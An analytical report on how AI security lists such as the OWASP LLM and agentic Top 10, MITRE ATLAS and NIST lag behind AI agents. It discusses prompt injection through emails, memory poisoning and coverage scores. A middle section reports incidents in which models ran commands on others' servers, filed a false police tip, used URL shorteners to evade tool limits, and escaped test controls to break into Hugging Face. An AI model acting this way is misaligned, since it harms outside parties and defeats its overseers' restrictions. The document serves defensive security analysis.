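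This model's weakest assumption is that new attacks are evenly spread over time. They tend to follow new products. Attackers could poison ChatGPT's memory only after it gained that feature, and malicious tool descriptions became a practical concern only once developers were connecting agents to tools they hadn't written. A product that becomes popular just after an edition comes out can attract most of its early attacks before the next one. Publishers can shorten the wait with an interim release, as OWASP did with version 1.1.

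Updating a ranked list more often wouldn't solve the problem of limited space. OWASP's list has only ten places, so OWASP has to fit a new attack into an existing entry or remove another entry. An attack can therefore be well known for years without getting its own entry, even if the editors agree that it is serious.

### From the list to a test and an audit

After a list adds an attack, somebody still has to write a test for it. Memory poisoning is hard to test because its effect can appear long after the attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves a malicious document during a routine web search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point.

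A tester who starts a new conversation for every attack will miss this. To catch it, the tester has to plant the false memory, end the session, start another and check whether the agent's behaviour has changed. The tester also has to clear the memory between trials so that one attack can't affect the results of the next.

Chu surveyed 116 papers on the security of AI agents published between January 2021 and April 2026, 13 of them about benchmarks and evaluation. None of the benchmarks tested attacks that work across sessions, almost two years after Rehberger demonstrated one. But the number of surveyed papers on cross-session attacks through memory grew from three to six in the last year of that period, and one method planted its false memories 98.2% of the time.

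This survey is some of the best evidence of a delay in testing, but one person classified all the papers, and the search left out most vendor material and conference talks. So a commercial tool could have had a good test for memory poisoning without appearing in the survey.

If a supplier is audited once a year, a new test will wait six months on average for the next audit. With the 13 months for a listing and, say, two months for a vendor to update its preset, the total is 21 months.

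The mail assistant could easily do worse than this average. Its maker might have given it a memory in 2024 to learn which messages a user cares about. OWASP's ranked entry on memory poisoning appeared in December 2025. If the maker's testing vendor added a test in February 2026 and the annual audit was in June, the bank would get its first test result for this attack 25 months after Rehberger's demonstration. In the meantime, the maker could have had two clean audits that didn't test for it.

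A supplier can avoid most of this delay by writing its own test, if it has a few engineers who read security research.

### How much agents change between editions

The lag matters more because AI agents change between editions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has measured how quickly agents' abilities grow. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR estimates the expert's time for each task, then fits a curve to the agent's results to find the horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, though the agent itself usually works several times faster.

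METR (2026) reports that in its original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months for the plot that preceded METR's November 2026 update. Over the 20.5 months between the last two editions of the LLM list, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 7.6 if it doubled every seven months, or about 35 if it doubled every four.

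The growth rate is more reliable than any single model's time horizon. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed human experts on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

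METR's latest results also show that progress is uneven. Models did much better on tasks with a checkable answer than on tasks that needed judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update on these results, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

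Progress may also be getting faster. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate compares the year to October 2026 with the year before it, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project.

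At twice the speed, models would improve as much during the 20 months an edition lasts as they previously did in 40. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, equivalent to 22 to 58 months. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times, or 28 months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

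These figures measure abilities, not new kinds of attack, so they don't show that a list becomes 35 times less useful between editions. An email with hidden instructions can work in much the same way against an agent that manages ten-minute tasks and one that manages ten-hour tasks. But developers will probably give the more capable agent more tools and permissions, so a successful attack can do more damage. Attackers can use better models too, and METR's tasks include cybersecurity work. The bank may therefore learn little from a supplier's old test results about what an attack could do to the current product.

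### Frameworks older than the agents

Laws and management standards tend to change more slowly than OWASP's lists. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared the publication dates of the frameworks they map with the period when companies began to deploy agents. Every framework with binding obligations was final before or during that period, and most of the voluntary frameworks were older too. The ones that cover agents directly all date from 2025 or later, including the OWASP agentic list, IBM's AI Risk Atlas and AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents.

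Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute this to how institutions work. Regulators and standards bodies need years to negotiate a text, while agents went from a new idea to a common product in roughly 18 months. Regulators could amend their frameworks, issue guidance on the existing ones or write new ones for agents. Guidance is likely to be quickest because it doesn't change the law.

The EU AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and cybersecurity from high-risk systems, and that duty still applies when a system that screens job applicants becomes an agent. The vague wording frustrates auditors, but it probably helps the Act stay relevant for longer than it would with a precise list of attacks from 2024.

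The Eticas comparison is better evidence of missing detail than of missing legal duties. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found only a weak match between their agent category and the EU AI Act, and none with ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's Generative AI Profile. They conclude that an audit of an agent against the Act or the ISO standard will be partial, and that auditors also need a source written for agents. Eticas judged the matches itself, but the publication dates don't depend on its judgment.

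### What goes out of date and what lasts

The age of a list may matter less than these figures suggest, because broad categories last a long time. Prompt injection has been first in all three editions of the LLM list. The definition in version 1.0 already covered attackers who manipulate "inputs from external sources" (OWASP, 2023). A team that applied that definition in August 2023 would have tested the mail assistant with hostile emails. When the assistant later gained a memory, the team might also have considered attacks on it, since the same hostile emails can poison a memory.

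The topics changed little between the last two editions. Eric notes that all ten entries from the 2025 edition remained in the 2026 one, in a different order. OWASP renamed one of them, "system prompt leakage", to "hidden context exposure" and widened it to include tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. The change reflects how much more text developers now give a model, but the worry is still that outsiders will extract it.

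This is a good argument for keeping the categories, but a weak one for keeping old tests. A category as broad as prompt injection can take in new attacks for years without changing its name, and the supplier's row can stay green all that time without anyone testing those attacks. If the maker of the mail assistant sent all 200 hostile emails in separate sessions with the memory turned off, it could honestly report that it had tested for prompt injection, but it would have learned nothing about memory poisoning.

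Ranks go out of date much faster than categories. Insecure output handling was second in 2023 and is now tenth, under a slightly different name. In a single edition, unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth and excessive agency rose from sixth to third. OWASP attributed the rise of excessive agency to the damage that agents can do. A company that divided its testing budget by rank in July 2026 would have had reason to change the allocation in August.

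Names don't last very well either. The last four entries in the 2023 list were insecure plugin design, excessive agency, overreliance and model theft, and only excessive agency still has its name. Other entries now mostly cover the concerns behind the other three. For example, unbounded consumption includes attempts to extract a model, and misinformation covers people who act on false output. MITRE similarly renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in October 2025.

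Renaming a risk can break the link between an old test result and a current category. Galdon Clavell and colleagues ran their worked example on leaked personal data against version 2.0.0 of their taxonomy. By version 3.0.0, they had renamed the risk, widened it to include other confidential information, and gone from three mechanisms to four. The old identifier now redirects to the new one, and each audit records the version it used. Auditors can therefore still find an old result, but they have to test the new mechanism.

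Mitigation advice tied to a particular design can become inadequate within one or two editions. Limiting how many requests a user can send helps control costs when each request leads to one answer. OWASP warns in its 2026 edition that this is no longer enough, because an agent can turn a single request into a long chain of tool calls.

Advice that limits what a compromised model can do holds up better because it doesn't depend on recognising a particular attack. Eric went through the mitigations in the 2026 edition and found that six of the ten entries relied on the same few measures: giving the model as few permissions as possible, having other software decide what it is allowed to do, and checking its output before using it.

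For example, OWASP's earlier advice was to give the mail assistant read-only access. Without permission to send mail, the assistant can't forward messages through the user's account, whether the hostile instruction comes from an email, a poisoned memory or a tool description. Read-only access wouldn't have stopped the Postmark add-on, because its own code copied the messages. To guard against that, the company would have had to check the add-on before installing it and again after every update.

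## What do the lists miss when the system is an agent?

Read-only access protects the mail assistant's user even from attacks that nobody predicted. Other security advice depends more on how the software behaves. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) argue that most existing frameworks assume that software follows a predictable path, has clear boundaries between what it trusts and what it doesn't, keeps no memory between runs, and is attacked through inputs that someone could identify as hostile. They argue that none of these assumptions holds once several agents work together. A single agent can break most of them too.

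### Four assumptions about software

A tester can list and check the paths through a conventional program because its developers wrote them all, but an agent's next step depends on the text in the model's context. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a user asks an agent for the company's third-quarter revenue, which should take a simple sum. But if the user has just asked to see customer data, the agent may join the customer records to the financial ones, using more access than the question requires. A tester who tried only the revenue question would miss this.

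Developers of a conventional web application check outside input and then trust it. When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, and the second agent usually can't see how the first produced it. If the first misreads a customer number in a conversation, the second may open the wrong customer's account. The number is valid and comes from a trusted part of the system, so an ordinary check at the boundary would let it through.

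When a program has no memory, testers can treat each run as independent. That assumption does not hold in Chu's example, where a poisoned document affects an unrelated session weeks later. Shared memory makes the problem worse. If everyone at the bank used a mail assistant with a common memory, a hostile email to one clerk could distort the summaries another clerk reads.

Filters scan for text that resembles an attack, but an agent can do harm without receiving any. Nguyen and colleagues describe a tool labelled "Execute security scan", which might only inspect a system or might change it extensively. An agent that chose the wrong tool because of this label could disrupt the system even though none of the text in its context was malicious. Chu adds that harm can come from a combination of actions, each of which the agent had permission to take.

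The four assumptions describe older frameworks better than recent ones. OWASP's agentic list has entries on poisoned memory, messages between agents and agents that depart from their tasks. But Chu also criticizes schemes that sort threats by type of attack, and that criticism applies to new lists too. An "adversarial input" can be a tiny numerical change to what the model receives or a document that poisons its memory. Developers address the first in the model and the second in the software that manages the memory, so they can't tell from the category where to put a control.

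### Scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to measure the gap. They wrote an 86-chapter description of modern agent systems and prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each part of it. The model produced about 1,700 candidates, and the final scheme has 193 main threats in nine categories. They scored 16 frameworks on each threat, giving 1 for minimal coverage, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct mitigation.

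OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the project behind the agentic list, had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. MITRE ATLAS had 52.8% and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework had 48.7%. Five of the threats had no coverage in any framework.

The 65.3% figure appears to conflict with another statement in the same abstract, that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. OWASP's overall share is a weighted average of its shares in the nine categories, so if it covers 65.3% of all the threats, it must cover at least 65.3% of the threats in at least one category.

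The likely explanation is that Nguyen and colleagues use "coverage" in two senses. The 65.3% appears to include every threat on which OWASP scored 2 or 3 (126 of 193). OWASP scored 3 on only 28 of the 193 threats (14.5%), and ATLAS on 19 (9.8%). If "majority coverage" means a direct mitigation for most threats in a category, the abstract's statement could be true. A supplier that quotes the 65.3% to a buyer should therefore explain that most of that coverage is partial or indirect.

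OWASP's average score can be worked out from the same figures. About 50.8% of the threats scored 2 and 14.5% scored 3, with the rest at 1:

average score = 1 + 0.508 + (2 × 0.145) ≈ 1.80

Nguyen and colleagues had set 2 as the minimum they expected, so on this reading even the leading framework falls short.

The 16 frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, which covers the risks of an agent behaving differently when it gets the same input twice. The average score was 1.231, and since no score can be lower than 1, at least 77% of the scores were 1s. Data leakage averaged 1.340, so at least 66% of its scores were 1s.

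The result for data leakage looks odd, given that OWASP ranks sensitive information disclosure second on its LLM list. The way Nguyen and colleagues chose their threats probably explains much of it. They instructed the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single models, including in NIST's own publications. This kept the study on its subject but removed many threats that older frameworks handle well. NIST would probably have scored higher with those threats included.

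The threats are also uncertain. According to the abstract, domain experts validated them, but the method section describes an initial review by one professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI. The team was still searching the literature for evidence of which threats had moved from theory to real attacks. Some threats also overlap. Two items concern suggestions in a user's software that run tools without showing it, so a framework that ignores this problem loses marks twice.

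The 65.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how many real attacks OWASP's guidance would stop. The ranking of the frameworks is more believable, though it's unsurprising that guidance written for agents did best on threats to agents. OWASP's lead was strongest in the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office led on development and operation, so a company that already runs an agent may get more from the toolkit.

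The cruder comparison by Chang and colleagues at Cisco offers a partial check. It gave ATLAS a "no" for systems with several agents and tools, while Nguyen and colleagues credited ATLAS with some coverage of more than half the threats. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because 193 separate scores can reflect indirect help that a single grade ignores. The two teams may also have graded different versions, since MITRE was adding agent techniques to ATLAS around this time. Both comparisons put OWASP ahead of ATLAS on agents, but they disagree too much for a buyer to rely on either one's figures.

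Chu sorted research papers, rather than frameworks, into a grid of seven layers of an agent system and four timescales of attack. Seven of the 28 cells contained no published defence, although researchers had documented attacks in three of those seven. The six cells that cover slow or hidden attacks on groups of agents, on the wider ecosystem of tools and on governance make up 21% of the grid but received only 6.3% of the assignments of papers to cells. If this is right, better editing can't fill every gap in the lists, because researchers haven't yet published defences against some attacks.

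### Harm without an attacker

Most of these threats still involve someone who wants to do harm, but no such person was involved when Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had given the model the job of inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and performing them. The model filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

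The tip was one of several events Anthropic found when it reviewed records of its tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

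Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic didn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, so readers can't tell from the report how common this is.

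Other tests had worse results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, the model acted outside the test, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

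Anthropic also found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. That search missed some transcripts with internet access, so Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident until August, seven months after it happened.

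In the most serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, though OpenAI's own customer data was unaffected. OpenAI describes what the models did as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

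These rates don't apply to the bank's mail assistant, because the serious incidents happened in cybersecurity tests where the developers had asked the models to attack something and had reduced their safeguards. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic ran an automated search of about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found no others as severe. That is a far lower rate than nine in 43, but in most of those transcripts the model had much less opportunity to cause harm. The false police tip is closer to everyday use, since the task had nothing to do with hacking.

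For Hugging Face, the July incident was a security breach, and its staff had to deal with it whether or not a person had ordered it. Some people would still call all this a problem of AI safety and leave it out of a security list. Chang and colleagues define AI security partly as protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, and AI safety as helping to ensure that they behave ethically and reliably. By those definitions, the false tip is a safety failure.

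### Which entry would have flagged these events?

The table lists Anthropic's four categories from October alongside the closest entries in OWASP's two current lists. The matches are a matter of judgment.

| What Claude did | LLM list | Agentic list | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on somebody else's server | Excessive agency | Rogue agents | Partial. "Unexpected code execution" sounds closer but is about an attacker taking over the agent's machine |
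| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Excessive agency | Tool misuse | Good, if the team had asked whether the test needed real forms |
| Reached data behind a token or a fee | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse | Good for a misused token, weak for an unpaid fee |
| Got around limits on its fetch tool | Excessive agency | Rogue agents | Weak for excessive agency, because the developer had already restricted the tool |

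Every category has a plausible entry, and in the LLM list that entry is always excessive agency. Because it matches every category, it is a useful warning but a vague one. A team could have tested for it by checking that an agent can't delete files, for example, and learned nothing about whether the agent would send forms to the police.

"Rogue agents" fits most of the cases if departing from a task includes ignoring the limits on how to do it. That reading is reasonable, but a tester could easily miss it. In Anthropic's account of persistence, the model keeps trying to do what it was asked, so it would pass a test that checks only whether an agent is pursuing some other goal.

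ATLAS is less helpful because it catalogues what adversaries do. An analyst could use it to describe how Claude ran commands on the server, but only by treating Claude as the adversary. Companies normally consult ATLAS to find out what outsiders could do to their systems. A team that thinks only about defending its agent may never consider what the agent could do to outsiders, which was the problem in these incidents. An organisation can use NIST's framework to manage any kind of harm, but the framework is too general to have prompted a test of real web forms.

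The four incidents in Anthropic's September report began with an ordinary configuration mistake. Neither of OWASP's AI lists has a separate entry for this kind of mistake, although its web list has long had one. A team that tested its agent against both AI lists might still have connected it to the wrong network.

The OpenAI incident shows a problem with marking entries as "not applicable". The agentic list has an entry on insecure communication between agents, which is mainly about forged messages. OpenAI hadn't enabled communication between agents in many of its training environments, so a reviewer could reasonably have skipped that entry. The agents found ways to communicate anyway, and some adopted goals from one another, so messages could do damage without being forged.

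### Vulnerability numbers and the duty to report

Security teams track many software flaws by their numbers in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which lists specific flaws in specific products. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts flaws by type. A bank can look up a CVE number, check whether it runs an affected version and install the fix. This works well when the fault is in the software and every copy of that version has it.

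Suppose the bank lets its mail assistant send messages because its staff need it to, and the assistant sends one client's account details to another client. The mail service accepted a valid login, and the assistant used a permission the bank had given it. Another company could run the same version with read-only access and not face this risk. The maker might make the mistake rarer by improving the model, but there may be no specific flaw to assign a number to and no patch that removes the problem. The quickest fix is probably for the bank to change its own settings.

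CWE does slightly better, because its types include software that runs with unnecessary privileges. That covers an assistant that had permission to send mail but never needed it, though not one that needed the permission and used it badly.

Some failures of AI products do fit the numbering system. EchoLeak, the data-stealing attack that OWASP cites for goal hijacking, has a CVE number, and Microsoft could fix the flaw in its own assistant. The OpenAI models also exploited real software vulnerabilities, which the software's makers can number and repair. But each repair closes only one route, and an agent inclined to look for a way around its restrictions may find another.

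The EU's Cyber Resilience Act bases a legal reporting duty on the same idea of a vulnerability in a product. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn their national response team about an actively exploited vulnerability and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Under the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited if a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission.

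If criminals used a flaw in the mail assistant's code to read customers' messages, its maker would have to report it. The misdirected account details wouldn't trigger that duty because there was no malicious actor and perhaps no vulnerability. The Act also wouldn't cover the bank's choice of permissions for the assistant because, as Constantin notes, it governs products, not how a company deploys an agent.

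Other duties may fill part of this gap. The Act also requires manufacturers to report severe incidents that affect a product's security, which could cover some agent failures. The bank might have to tell a data protection authority about the leak, since EU law treats an accidental disclosure of personal data as a breach. But that report would be about the bank's data, and the assistant's other customers could easily never learn that their own copies might make the same mistake.

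### How much do the lists already cover?

OWASP's lists already cover much of this. Excessive agency, as OWASP defines it, doesn't require an attacker. A model with too many permissions can do damage because of a hostile email, an ambiguous request or its own mistake. The agentic list has included an entry on rogue agents since December 2025, so the lists weren't late for the Philadelphia tip or the break-in at Hugging Face, both of which came seven months later.

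OWASP's usual advice, to limit permissions and have a person approve risky actions, is also sound. Anthropic did something similar after its own incidents. Rijo reports that it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. If someone had applied the excessive agency entry in July and asked whether the test needed to submit forms on live websites, the police would probably never have received the tip.

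This reply is weaker when the model got around a restriction the developer had imposed. Excessive agency is about the permissions that developers grant. OpenAI had tried to keep its models off the internet, and Anthropic had limited what Claude could fetch. A reviewer who looked only at the intended permissions would have found both restrictions in place. To find the problem, someone had to test whether the agent could get around them.

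Human approval can fail too. Nguyen and colleagues describe an approval button labelled "Update customer record" that hides a direct change to a production database. They also describe a workflow in which five agents each ask for approval during what the user sees as one job, until the user approves everything without reading it. A model generated these threats, so they are weaker evidence than a real incident, but they are plausible because people often click through cookie banners in the same way. The mail assistant's "send" button protects the user only if the user reads the draft and checks the address.

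The maker of the mail assistant could mark excessive agency as resolved after removing the permission to send mail. That would be an improvement, but it wouldn't show what the assistant does when it can't finish a job. To find out, testers could set up an isolated copy of the system with another way to send files, ask the read-only assistant to forward one, and see whether it stops and tells the user it can't. A red team hired to play an attacker might never try this, because the test needs only an ordinary request from an honest user.

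## Do the rankings match what goes wrong in practice?

If the mail assistant mishandled an honest user's request, the bank would probably change a setting and tell nobody outside. The failure would not appear in the public records that OWASP used, for the first time, to help rank the risks in its 2026 LLM list. Earlier editions ranked risks by practitioners' opinions. Neither the opinions nor the records directly measure how likely a risk is to affect a particular team, though a team might read the ranking that way.

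### From a ChatGPT draft to a vote

Steve Wilson, the project's founder, describes the list's origin in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book on LLM security. In spring 2023 he found plenty of research on AI security in general but little organised work on LLMs. He collected papers and blog posts and had ChatGPT summarise them. Then he gave it a few entries from OWASP's web list and asked it to draft a Top 10 for LLMs in a similar format.

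Wilson sent the draft to Jeff Williams, an OWASP founder who had written the first web list, to see whether the idea was novel and worth pursuing. Wilson didn't mention that a machine had written most of it, and Williams encouraged him.

This origin is slightly embarrassing, but it is little evidence about the current list, which hundreds of people have since debated and rewritten. The draft's lasting influence may be its ten-entry format, which it copied from a web list before anyone had counted how often each LLM risk caused harm.

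For every edition, hundreds of practitioners have judged what matters most, according to the security company ReversingLabs. When the project made its first list, researchers had already demonstrated prompt injection, but nobody had a long record of real attacks to count. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at that point, which slightly overstates the case.

### What the 7,714 incidents are

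For the 2026 edition, the project leaders gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. They built programs called classifiers to read each record and sort it by risk. They found enough detail to sort 6,639 records and excluded the other 1,075, about 14%.

These sources include vulnerability databases, which list flaws even if no attacker ever used them, and harm databases, which describe damage even if the product had no flaw. Unless OWASP weighted the records by severity, a bug that a researcher reported before it caused harm counts as much as a leak that exposed thousands of customers.

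Both kinds of database also miss many failures. A vulnerability database would probably have no entry for an assistant that sent one client's account details to another. Harm databases typically rely on news reports, which tend to cover failures that are visible and make a good story. Neither would include the supplier's own test, in which three of 200 hostile emails succeeded.

The classifiers will also have made some mistakes. Even a respectable error rate of 5% would put about 330 incidents in the wrong category. That would hardly matter for a risk with 2,000 incidents, but it could double the count for a risk with 330 if all the mislabelled incidents were assigned to it.

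Discarding records could also distort the result. A report might say that a chatbot leaked customer data without explaining how. If such vague reports were more common for some risks than others, dropping them would lower those risks' counts.

### What moved between 2025 and 2026

The table's last column gives each entry's role in a diagram in OWASP's 2026 edition, as Eric describes it. An entry vector is where an attack starts, an amplifier makes a successful attack worse, and an impact is the final damage.

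| Entry (2026 name) | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Change | Role in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 0 | Entry vector |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 0 | Impact |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Up 3 | Amplifier |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Down 1 | Entry vector |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Down 1 | Entry vector |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Up 4 | Impact |
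| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Up 2 | Impact |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | Down 1 | Amplifier |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Down 1 | Amplifier |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Down 5 | Amplifier |

The rankings changed less than they appear to have. Three entries rose and one fell a long way, but the other six stayed in the same order relative to one another. Supply chain, for instance, dropped a place only because excessive agency moved above it.

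The spread of agents pushed excessive agency up the list, but OWASP added little to the entry, according to the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術 in *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026). It concludes that a risk people had already described was now occurring in practice. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, says in OWASP's release that expert judgment and the incident record match most clearly on this entry, and that companies should start there. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in this advice.

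Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, is sceptical of the new rank. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that restricting it leaves a company less secure. But he is mainly objecting to the remedy, and excessive agency could cause many incidents even if he is right about how to prevent them.

Unbounded consumption rose further than excessive agency, which Invicti calls the biggest climb. OWASP changed the focus of the unbounded consumption entry from knocking a service offline to running up its owner's costs. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security points out that an agent can run up a large bill without an attacker if it keeps retrying a step that fails. Some of the rise may come from the entry's wider definition.

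OWASP also broadened its entry on improper output handling, which still fell to tenth and last place. The entry now includes model output containing control codes for a programmer's terminal, and chat windows that automatically fetch links the model has written, which can carry stolen data out. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, says the entry fell because everything above it became more urgent. He may be right, but we can't tell from the rank, because the entry would also have fallen if output handling had become safer and nothing else had changed.

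### What a 75/25 blend averages

The vote counted for three-quarters of the 2026 ranking and the incident data for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders favoured the vote because the list is a consensus product and because a single noisy year of data could wrongly override practitioners' judgment. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry "by a tier" where the vote and the data differed widely.

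Prompt injection came first in the vote. On incident counts alone it would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, so OWASP must have compared more than ten candidate risks. A weighted average of the two ranks wouldn't have kept it first. If it came eleventh on incidents, the best position consistent with missing the list, its average would be:

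0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If that means the risk came second on both, its average rank is 2.0 and it should have taken first place. Any risk that came second in the vote would have ranked above prompt injection unless it came eighth or worse on incidents.

OWASP could have averaged scores instead, which record how far ahead a risk is. Suppose both the votes and the incident counts are on a scale from 0 to 1. Prompt injection scores 1.0 on votes and 0.05 on incidents, while sensitive information disclosure scores 0.6 and 0.9:

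prompt injection = 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.76

information disclosure = 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68

Prompt injection stays first. But if information disclosure had scored 0.8 in the vote, its total would be about 0.83 and the two would swap places. To stay first under these weights, prompt injection must lead in the vote by more than a third of the amount by which it trails on incidents.

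Readers can learn little from the incident data's one-quarter weight without knowing how widely the scores are spread. Suppose every risk scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the vote, which carries the other three-quarters, while incident scores ran from 0 to 1. After weighting, the vote could separate two risks by at most 0.15 points, and the incident data could separate them by up to 0.25. The incident data would then have more influence on the order, despite its smaller weight.

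The accounts by ReversingLabs and Invicti give the weights but no formula, and they differ on how OWASP used them. ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and data determined every final rank. If so, prompt injection came first because its lead in the vote outweighed its low incident count. Invicti says it came first mainly because of what OWASP calls the "defense effect", the idea that heavily defended risks produce few public incidents. If the editors considered this when setting the rank, they added a third factor, their own judgment about why the count was low. A reader would need the vote and data scores for every candidate risk to tell which account is right.

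The vote and the data measure different things, whatever formula combines them. Patel says the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and the data shows what has caused real harm. That overstates what the data shows, since it includes flaws that may never have hurt anyone. The voters may also be biased, because many people who know this field well work for companies that sell defences. Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and Constantin advises readers to keep both of his roles in mind.

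### Do strong defences explain the low count?

OWASP argues that prompt injection has few public incidents because "teams fight injection hard". For example, a bank that spends heavily on stopping hostile emails should have fewer successful attacks to report, even if it receives just as many of them.

The trouble is that a low count can come about in several ways. The number of public incidents is roughly the number of attempts, multiplied by the share that succeed, multiplied by the share of successes that somebody notices and publishes. These invented figures all produce 50 public incidents:

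| Situation | Attempts | Share that succeed | Successful attacks | Share made public | Public incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Poor reporting | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Few attackers | 200 | 50% | 100 | 50% | 50 |

Poor reporting is a serious alternative to OWASP's explanation, and it doesn't require the defences to work. A user who asks for a summary may never learn that a hidden instruction also made the assistant forward a message. If the assistant's maker finds out, it can often change its hosted service without publishing anything. A company may also pay a researcher for a report and keep the details confidential.

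The classifiers could have produced the same pattern even if no reports were missing. Suppose a hostile email makes the mail assistant forward a confidential message. Prompt injection is the cause, excessive agency makes the damage possible, and sensitive information disclosure is the result. A news story would probably lead with the leak, so a classifier that assigned one label per incident could easily label it as disclosure. The injection attack would then be counted under a different risk.

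The changes in rank fit this explanation fairly well. All three impacts in OWASP's diagram either rose or kept a high place once the ranking included incident data. Of the three entry vectors, supply chain and poisoning each slipped a place, and prompt injection would have fallen off the list if the ranking had used only that data. This is only weak evidence, because the votes may have changed too, and supply chain and poisoning both slipped because a single amplifier rose.

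Each explanation makes predictions that somebody could test:

| Why the count is low | What else should be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Attacks succeed much more often on similar products with weaker defences | Success rates are about the same |
| Victims don't notice or report attacks | Private records contain many successes that never became public | Private records contain few successes too |
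| Classifiers file injections under their results | Experts who reread reported leaks often find an injection behind them | Experts rarely find one |
| Attackers seldom use injection | Decoy systems receive few attempts | Decoy systems receive many |

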